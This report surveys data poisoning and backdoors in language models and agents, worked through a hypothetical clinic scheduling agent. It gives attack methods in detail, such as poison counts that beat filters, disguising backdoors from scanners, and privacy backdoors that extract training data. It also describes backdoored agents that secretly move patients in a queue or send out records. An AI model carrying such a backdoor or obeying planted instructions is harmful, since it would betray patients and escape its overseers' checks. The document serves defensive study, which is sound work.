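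Every attack also requires an agent that can do what the attacker wants. The researchers gave their web agent an extra action for sending data to other servers. They argue that such tools are common, and that an attacker could make an agent without one delete data or change permissions instead. But a different action may be easier to notice. When they trained an agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69 per cent of the time, but the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks. The clinic's agent can send email, which would be enough to steal data without drawing attention.

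Criminals already attack agents through skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. One group had produced more than half of these, and the registries removed them all. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from another source, ClawHub, and 86.3 per cent of them contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most were conventional malware packaged as skills, and the attackers hadn't needed to train anything.

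There seems to be no public record of a trained-in backdoor in a deployed agent that uses tools. This is only mildly reassuring, because Liu's team searched for malicious code and instructions but excluded attacks on the underlying model, so it would have missed such a backdoor. A victim might miss it too. Anna Brandt, for example, would have no reason to complain about an appointment that was booked correctly.

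## Defences against poisoned data and backdoors

A backdoored agent may not give anyone a reason to complain, so the clinic has to look for poisoning itself. Its engineers can check the training data, train in a way that limits the influence of a few examples, examine the finished model, or restrict what the agent can do. Ordinary data security isn't enough, because a poisoner can send the clinic a letter by the same route as any patient. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* points out that access controls and encryption don't adequately protect against poisoning.

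### Provenance and filtering

A provenance record lists who supplied each document, when and from where. The publisher of a dataset can also hash it and sign the hash with a secret key, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that it hasn't changed since its release. This stops an attacker who buys an expired web domain and swaps the images on it. It doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher hashed it, as with a Wikipedia snapshot that includes a vandalised article.

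Provenance records are more useful for limiting how much any one person contributes. If an attacker needs 100 poisoned letters and the clinic trains on at most five from each patient, the attacker has to pose as 20 patients. Engineers can also use the records to find everything else a suspected sender contributed, although they would then have to retrain the model without it.

A filter scores each document and removes the suspicious ones. It may look for outliers, meaning documents unlike the rest of the corpus, or use a language model to judge whether a text looks malicious. Suppose a developer has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. It removes

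0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents

0.001 × 199,999,750 ≈ 200,000 clean documents

Only about one in 890 of the flagged documents is poisoned. Checking them by hand, at one a minute, would take more than 400 eight-hour days. But the developer can delete them all unread, because losing 0.1 per cent of the corpus does little harm.

The filter leaves 25 poisoned documents. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly's team found, this is probably too few for a backdoor like theirs, since even 100 documents failed at every model size. The attacker's answer is to plant 2,500, so that 250 get through. A filter that catches a share c of the poison multiplies the number an attacker must plant by

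1 / (1 − c)

This is a serious obstacle for someone who edits pages by hand, but not for someone who posts comments with a program. The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test documents on it and plant only those that pass.

Filters for agent traces are much worse than the one in this example. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the environment in which a teacher model served a shop's customers, and tested four safety models as filters. The most sensitive one caught 20.8 per cent of the poisoned traces and flagged 50.3 per cent of the clean data. A developer who relied on it would have kept 158 of the 200 poisoned traces. That is more than the 100 that were enough when the team poisoned traces directly. Two of the other safety models caught none, and the team suggests that the attacker's instructions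 had hijacked the safety models too.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A filter that reads the text can catch poisoned data only if the text contains signs of the poisoning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, and the student sometimes came to favour the same animal.

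In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor can pass between models in this way. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write 90,000 number sequences. The sequences contained neither the trigger nor any French, so no filter could have found either. A student model trained on them still answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name, and for none with a man's name. The rate was 20.2 per cent for women's names that the teacher hadn't seen in training.

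However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry far more information than the numbers alone. Someone who contributes only text can't supply those probabilities. The team reports a transfer from ordinary text, but that took 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher. The original effect also required the teacher and student to share a base model; for instance, it didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

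*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. Dubiński's team used LoRA for every student in their main experiments, so their results can't rule this out.

Checking the meaning of the text more strictly doesn't solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it isn't a reliable defence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that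 can keep a model from expressing such a trait when only a minority of its datasets carry it, though the model still learns it.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly. If the clinic bought synthetic patient letters, it would need to know which model wrote them, and to be especially careful if that model was built on the same base model as its own.

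### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy also limits how much one poisoned record can raise the chance of a backdoor. As with the repeated door code, this limit grows by a factor of e^ε with each additional record. With ε = 2, the guarantee allows 250 poisoned records to raise the chance by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰, so it rules nothing out. The noise may still prevent the backdoor in practice, but that can only be confirmed by experiment.

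Another approach is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. The developer uses a hash of each document to assign it to one part, so a poisoned document can affect only one model. Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. An attacker with m poisoned documents can change at most m votes. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the answer is certain to stay the same if

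n₁ − n₂ > 2m

Unlike a filter, this works against any poison, however well disguised, but it requires many models, each trained on little data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the gap must exceed 500, which requires at least 501 models that all agree. If the clinic had 20,000 letters, each model would learn from about 40. When Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2020, they could guarantee the answers for half the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, against only nine inserted images.

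The protection may be much better in practice than the guarantee. If the clinic used ten models, each would get about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, probably too few to implant anything. At 250 documents per model, an attacker would need 1,500 to control six of the ten votes, even if they could choose which model received each document. But running ten models costs ten times as much. The models also seldom write the same sentence, so voting suits a short decision, such as which tool to call, better than a reply to a patient.

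### Searching the finished model

Activation clustering uses a trained model to find poison in its own training data. Engineers run the training examples through the model, record its hidden states, and split the examples under each label into two groups based on how similar their hidden states are. In the road-sign network, genuine speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker would have the same label but activate different neurons, so the poisoned images might form a small, separate group. The method is harder to apply to a language model, whose training text has no such labels. The clinic couldn't use it on its base model because it doesn't have the supplier's training data.

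Most research on finished models therefore assumes that the defender has only the weights. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is fast, but it works less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which was more successful, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave.

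Trigger inversion often uses the same kind of gradient search as the model inversion attack that reconstructs faces. This search works by making small adjustments, but one word can't be gradually changed into another. The detector PICCOLO avoids this problem by replacing the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually.

The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. In one language-model round, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators then tested them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. AUC varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing, so weaker backdoors may be harder to detect. In an earlier round on question answering, though,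 weaker backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to overfit to the models in a particular round. Clean models complicated the tests because they sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like triggers, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass. The programme didn't cover agents or language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and the report calls today's largest models an unsolved security challenge.

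### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a backdoor scanner that needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
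2. It looks for fragments that recur in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and calculates how much it behaves like a trigger.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments, and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in the third step is the average over several prompts of

γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, which is surprisingly little for a trigger. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the next token is nearly certain. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the fragment makes it write something else.

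The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (87.8 per cent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass such a test about one time in 18.

The team also tested its own models with BAIT, the detector that had won TrojAI's language-model rounds. BAIT finished in time on three families of models, with detection rates between 43 and 92 per cent, which supports the TrojAI report's warning about overfitting.

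A scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The last step of the scan used software that finds security flaws to catch the insecure-code backdoors. The clinic would need an equivalent test for an agent that quietly moves someone up the queue.

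Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model write freely whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, managed to reconstruct such triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

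### Other searches, and attackers who adapt

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested methods of searching for backdoor triggers on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knew what harmful behaviour to look for. Gradient search never recovered a trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make even an unpoisoned model misbehave. A search that tried about 24,000 tokens one by one, and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour, did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

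This result is limited because the team had added the real trigger to the list. Trying every token on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and trying every ordered pair of tokens would take about 86 billion. The clinic's queue-jumping phrase might be five words long, which would require far more. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, but they found that unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks can be a warning sign.

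A scan can also fail once an attacker knows about it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models, without running them. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the scan examined and disguised those layers, the scan found none of 16. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight of these models disguised with random noise. The experiments used small models, but the drop is a good reason to distrust detection rates from tests in which the attacker did not try to hide the backdoor.

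Watch the Weights, the detector tested on Boisvert's agents, has the opposite weakness, since it flagged nearly every harmless task too.

### Probes and pruning

A probe doesn't look for the trigger. It reads the model's hidden state h while the model is working and calculates

s = w · h + b

where the developer has set w and b in advance, using examples of contrasting behaviour. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes detected this in deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples contained no trigger.

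A probe with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of the clinic's 1,000 monthly requests, which someone could check by hand. The probe might miss the queue-jumping backdoor, though, because moving an appointment looks much like the agent's normal work. Reese and colleagues also found that the performance of probes depended significantly on how the attacker had trained the behaviour into the model.

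Pruning may weaken a backdoor once a developer knows it exists. In the road-sign network, deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean images should remove the sticker detector. Language models are harder to prune this way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger, and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the response, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working. Removing certain other features did suppress it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor, so a developer who tests only the known trigger after pruning may not notice that other words still work.

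In one TrojAI experiment, a team used reconstructed triggers to help remove backdoors, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 12 independent tries would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

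Better scanners can't detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer, as in *BadNets*.

In one construction, the company adds to the model a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the company wants. If secure signatures exist, someone with only query access cannot efficiently find an input on which the model differs from the clean version. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the check.

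The other construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, the customer would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm.

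These assumptions are unproven but standard in cryptography, and they imply that no efficient scanner is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every model. The backdoors in today's language models may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on.

Poisoned data alone probably couldn't plant either kind of backdoor. A poisoner doesn't choose the model's random numbers and can't build a signature check into it. They could supply examples with valid signatures, but ordinary training would have to produce the checking procedure from strings that look random. The model would more likely memorise the examples or respond to any long random string, which a tester could discover. This argument doesn't prove that such an attack is impossible, but the theorem gives the clinic more reason to worry about the company that supplied its base model than about patients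 who write letters.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Since no test can show that a model is clean, the clinic should also limit the damage a backdoor could do. These measures, which Truong-Le and colleagues call containment, include running the agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the permissions it needs, restricting its network access, and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may ignore instructions in its prompt.

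The clinic's mail tool could take the recipient's address from the patient's record and refuse any other. A backdoored agent that tried to send Anna Brandt's file to an outsider would then get an error, whatever the trigger was. The lookup tool could return only that she needs a 20-minute review and can't drive, which would leave less to steal. Every other channel that could carry data out needs the same attention. If the agent can also search the web, it can hide her diagnosis in a query, as Zhang and Pei's agents did with their users' details.

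Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing an action that is part of its job. The clinic's agent must be able to move appointments, so it can also move the attacker up the queue. The clinic could require a receptionist to approve any change that puts one patient ahead of several others. It would have to limit approval to unusual changes and serious ones, such as cancelling a biopsy, because a receptionist who has to approve every booking will soon approve them without reading.

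Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested the safeguard in only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon. A mail tool that can write only to the patient is easier to trust than a scanner because a few lines of code determine its behaviour. The clinic should still check that the agent cannot reach the mail server any other way.

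## Attacks that combine poisoning with data leakage

A patient could poison the clinic's training data to get a better place in the queue, but also to make the finished model reveal what other patients wrote. Cryptographers have long known of similar attacks, in which someone decrypts a message by altering the encrypted text and watching how the receiving system reacts. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to machine learning. The attacker in the paper adds examples to the training set once, and after that can only query the model.

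### Poison that exposes someone else's record

An attacker who wants to know whether a victim's record was in the training set has to make its presence affect the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of the record doesn't help, because the model will then memorise it whether or not the victim's own copy was there.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that labels an item by majority vote among the most similar training items, say the closest three. The attacker adds two copies of the target to the training set, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, plus a near-copy with the same wrong label. Querying the classifier once on the target then reveals whether the target was already in the training set. If it was, the original and its two copies are the closest three items, and the right label wins by two votes to one. If it wasn't, the near-copy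 takes the third place and the wrong label wins.

Neural networks don't count votes, but a related method works on them.

1. The attacker adds several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label.
2. Training pushes the model towards the wrong label.
3. If the victim's correctly labelled record is also in the training set, it pulls the other way. The model now finds this record surprising, so it changes the weights more than it otherwise would.
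4. After release, the attacker checks how much probability the model still gives the right label.

For one picture of a ship, models trained without poisoned data gave the right label a probability of at least 99.98 per cent, whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 poisoned copies in the training data, the probability was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent for models that had trained on the picture, and at most 2.4 per cent for the others. A probability above 2.4 per cent therefore revealed that a model had trained on the picture.

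| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples per target | Measure | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in the training set | 8 | Training images identified, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 7% | 59% |
| A person's sex, from demographic records | 16 | Women identified, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit number in a text | 64 | Median number of guesses needed | 9,018 | 230 |

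Eight images were about 0.03 per cent of the training set. The attack made the most difference for the records that had been safest. For the 5 per cent of images that were hardest to identify, four poisoned copies raised the success rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. A patient whose letter resembles everyone else's would normally be at little risk from membership inference, but poisoning removes much of that protection.

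The result for demographic records is also relevant to McSherry's objection to the warfarin study. Without poison, the attack was less accurate than imputation from the other fields, but with four or more poisoned copies it was more accurate. Imputation already draws on patterns in the wider population, so the extra accuracy is good evidence that the model leaked the person's own record.

The extraction result needs more caution. The researchers hid a random number after a passage of text and trained a small version of GPT-2 on it. The attacker added the passage 64 times, followed by zeros, so that the model expected zeros and the true number stood out. But the drop to 230 guesses also required the attacker to choose the passage that came before the secret. When the attacker knew the passage but couldn't choose it, poisoning increased the average leakage from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. Each bit halves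 the number of guesses, so the attacker needed about

2^(9.2 − 7.4) ≈ 3.5

times fewer guesses, not 39 times fewer. Someone trying to learn a patient's door code would usually be in this weaker position.

### Base models that capture fine-tuning data

The supplier of a base model can prepare it to capture a customer's data before the customer has collected any. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, did this by editing a few units of a network into "data traps". A unit calculates

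h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is its input and w and b are weights. When an input activates the unit, one training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg, where η is the step size and g is the slope of the error with respect to h. The attacker knows the original weights, and can recover the input by division:

x = (change in w) / (change in b)

If b falls by 0.5 and w changes by (−0.1, −0.4), the input was (0.2, 0.8). Later training would normally blur this record, so Feng and Tramèr made the first update large enough to switch the unit off permanently.

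They recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text classifiers, including nearly complete sentences, but needed the finished weights to do so. With queries alone, an attacker could tell with certainty whether one chosen record had been used, but could reconstruct whole inputs only from simple networks. The team didn't test models that write text, or fine-tuning that trains only an adapter. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), did include large language models. It found that a poisoned base model made membership inference against the fine-tuning data more successful with query access alone.

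Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, went further and extracted the fine-tuning text itself by querying the model. In their attack, a malicious supplier trains a base model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user message from its training data that begins with a given word. The supplier can only train this behaviour on its own data, but after a customer fine-tunes the model on new messages, the same instruction makes the model repeat those instead.

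The team fine-tuned the compromised models on 5,000 examples, then asked them for messages beginning with common words, collecting 2,000 answers per word. They recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the customer's messages word for word, and 94.9 per cent when they knew all the opening words and how often each occurred. In one comparison, the backdoor raised the share recovered from 9.1 to 39.6 per cent. The compromised models did as well as ordinary ones on general tests, so a customer would have had no reason to reject them.

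These rates may not hold for other data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) used the method as a comparison on mathematics and programming questions and recovered at most 4.5 per cent of them nearly word for word. The attack also depends on the customer training the model to predict users' messages as well as the replies. Several common fine-tuning tools do this by default, and the clinic did it so that its model would learn how patients ask for things.

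A compromised model can also leak the contents of its context window. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input has a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time, and the model was almost exactly as accurate on that task as a clean one.

### Malicious code that comes with a model

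Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, came with program code that the customer has to run. They wrote malicious code that searches the customer's data for passwords, phone numbers and similar strings during fine-tuning. The code numbers each secret and trains the model to return it when someone asks for it by number. It also adds a check code calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from an invented one.

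In the main tests, attackers recovered more than 98 per cent of planted secrets by querying the model. The customer's computer could be offline throughout training, because the secrets leaked later through the model's answers. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify the theft in any of 30 reviews.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026), a study of compromised open-source components, describes an attack on image classifiers through the training software instead of the base model. The attack code copies training images into the model's last layers before training starts and blocks later changes to those weights. Someone with the finished weights can then read the images back in less than a second. The team planted 100 images per model and recovered them almost perfectly. Compressing the weights to 8 bits, or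 removing 30 per cent of them and training further, damaged the images but left them recognisable.

The researchers gave this software to 30 final-year students with little deep learning experience. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with the help of a language model. Professional engineers might do better, but the clinic's two engineers probably haven't read all the code they run.

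### From a trace to a training set

The clinic can also make a leak possible by fine-tuning the model on its logs. Anna Brandt's request to move her check-up succeeded, so the engineers may select its trace for the next round of fine-tuning. If they make one training example from each of the four times the model ran, the training set will contain several copies of her remark about the custody hearing and of her diagnosis, which makes both easier to extract. Months later, a stranger who types "I need to move Tuesday's check-up because" might get her reason in reply. This could happen even if the clinic had since deleted the trace, because deleting it doesn't change the model's weights.

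The engineers could reduce this risk by training the model to predict only what the agent writes. That would protect the hearing, which only the patient mentioned. To protect her diagnosis, they would also have to remove the passages where the agent wrote about it in its reasoning and in the calendar.

A planted instruction can also reach the model through training on the agent's runs. Suppose a patient asks the agent, "Write an example of a letter asking to move a neurology appointment." The agent invents one, and the patient sends it back as a genuine request. Both runs look harmless and successful. If the engineers train on enough pairs like this, the model learns to answer requests for an example letter with a patient's letter, and some of the letters it has learned are real. Instructions planted on a web page can enter the training data too. Boisvert and colleagues trained a student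 model on the traces of a teacher model that had obeyed such instructions.

Furukawa and Oprea tested the letter trick with mathematics and programming questions instead of letters. They added 100 poisoned exchanges to 5,040 ordinary ones, then asked the trained model for questions on about 400 topics, an average of 100 times each. For one model, the share of other users' questions that it reproduced nearly word for word rose from 2.38 to 8.44 per cent. With 50 poisoned exchanges, the share was similar, at 8.84 per cent.

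In those runs, the attacker wrote both sides of each exchange. When the agent wrote the replies, as it does at the clinic, the share rose only to 3.49 per cent. It rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested, but never by more than about 1.1 percentage points. An increase of that size would still mean about 56 extra letters out of 5,040. The attacker would also have to work out which of 40,000 answers were real.

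### Who trains on conversations

Companies have trained on private conversations before. Li and colleagues cite a South Korean investigation of ScatterLab, a chatbot company that used private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains that federal and provincial regulators examined OpenAI's use of conversations to train early ChatGPT models. The regulators concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on personal information from users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start*. Li and colleagues add that the regulators found sensitive information in this material despite filtering and human review.

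Anthropic's rules for consumer data also cover agent runs. In August 2025, the company switched from an opt-in to an opt-out model for training on users' conversations, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) applies the change to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and extends data retention to five years for users who allow training. heise online's *Opt-out required* lists the Free, Pro and Max plans and the coding agent Claude Code among the services affected, and says that chats a user deletes are not used for future training.

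The policy tracker ConductAtlas reports in *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out* that a later privacy policy, effective from 12 January 2026, kept the same default. The policy also allowed training on conversations flagged for safety review or sent as feedback, even after a user had opted out. It doesn't cover data Anthropic processes for commercial customers. For those customers, Anthropic's *Data policies* listed a standard retention period of 30 days in September 2025, with zero data retention available for some connections.

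If the clinic buys commercial access, its agent's runs come under different terms from those that apply when a receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a personal account. Other providers set their own terms, so the clinic would need to check the terms of every company its prompts pass through.

### Which defences still work

Filters for poisoned data do badly against the letter trick because the poison consists of ordinary questions and answers. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tested missed 61 per cent of the poisoned examples, and most configurations caught none. If the attacker sent 100, about 61 would remain, more than the 50 that were enough in their tests. Removing duplicates would reduce eight identical poisoned images to one, but even one made membership inference 1.75 times as successful in Tramèr's experiment.

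Asking a base model to repeat its training data may not expose Zhang's backdoor either. With a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the model output 35.9 per cent of the customer's messages when given that phrase, but only 6.2 per cent when asked in plain words. Hiding token probabilities doesn't help, since these attacks need only text. Restricting the clinic's mail tool to the patient's own address doesn't help much, because an attacker who is also a patient can receive someone else's letter in an ordinary reply.

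Query limits are more useful against these attacks than against extraction of a single memorised passage. At 100 queries a day from one account, the 40,000 queries in Furukawa and Oprea's attack would take more than a year. Zhang's attack needed at least 100,000, which would take nearly three years. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, but the clinic might notice dozens of new patients all asking for example letters.

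Differential privacy still protects the victim's record when the rest of the training data is poisoned. Its guarantee compares training with and without that record, and the poison is present in both cases. The guarantee also holds for any base model, no matter how its supplier altered the weights. Li and colleagues found that training with ε = 4 reduced their attack's success to zero but removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning.

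A loose differential privacy guarantee, meaning one with a high ε, is much less safe when the base model is untrusted. Developers often accept a high ε because ordinary attacks recover far less data than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr came close to that theoretical limit with a tampered image classifier, and they consider values above 8 unsafe if the model's supplier may be malicious. At ε = 8, the guarantee would not limit an attacker's chance of guessing a three-digit door code, even if only one letter in the training data contained it.

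The guarantee also depends on the training software being trustworthy. Li and colleagues point out that malicious model code could switch the protection off, and code that copies images straight into the weights bypasses it. The clinic can avoid malicious model code by choosing a base model that runs on standard software and refusing any custom code that comes with it. It should also get its training tools from a trusted source.

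The most dependable protection is to leave private data out of training. Poisoning can't make a model's weights reveal a letter if the model was never trained on the letter or on replies and traces that repeat it. The clinic's engineers could still read traces to find faults, then write new training examples about invented patients.
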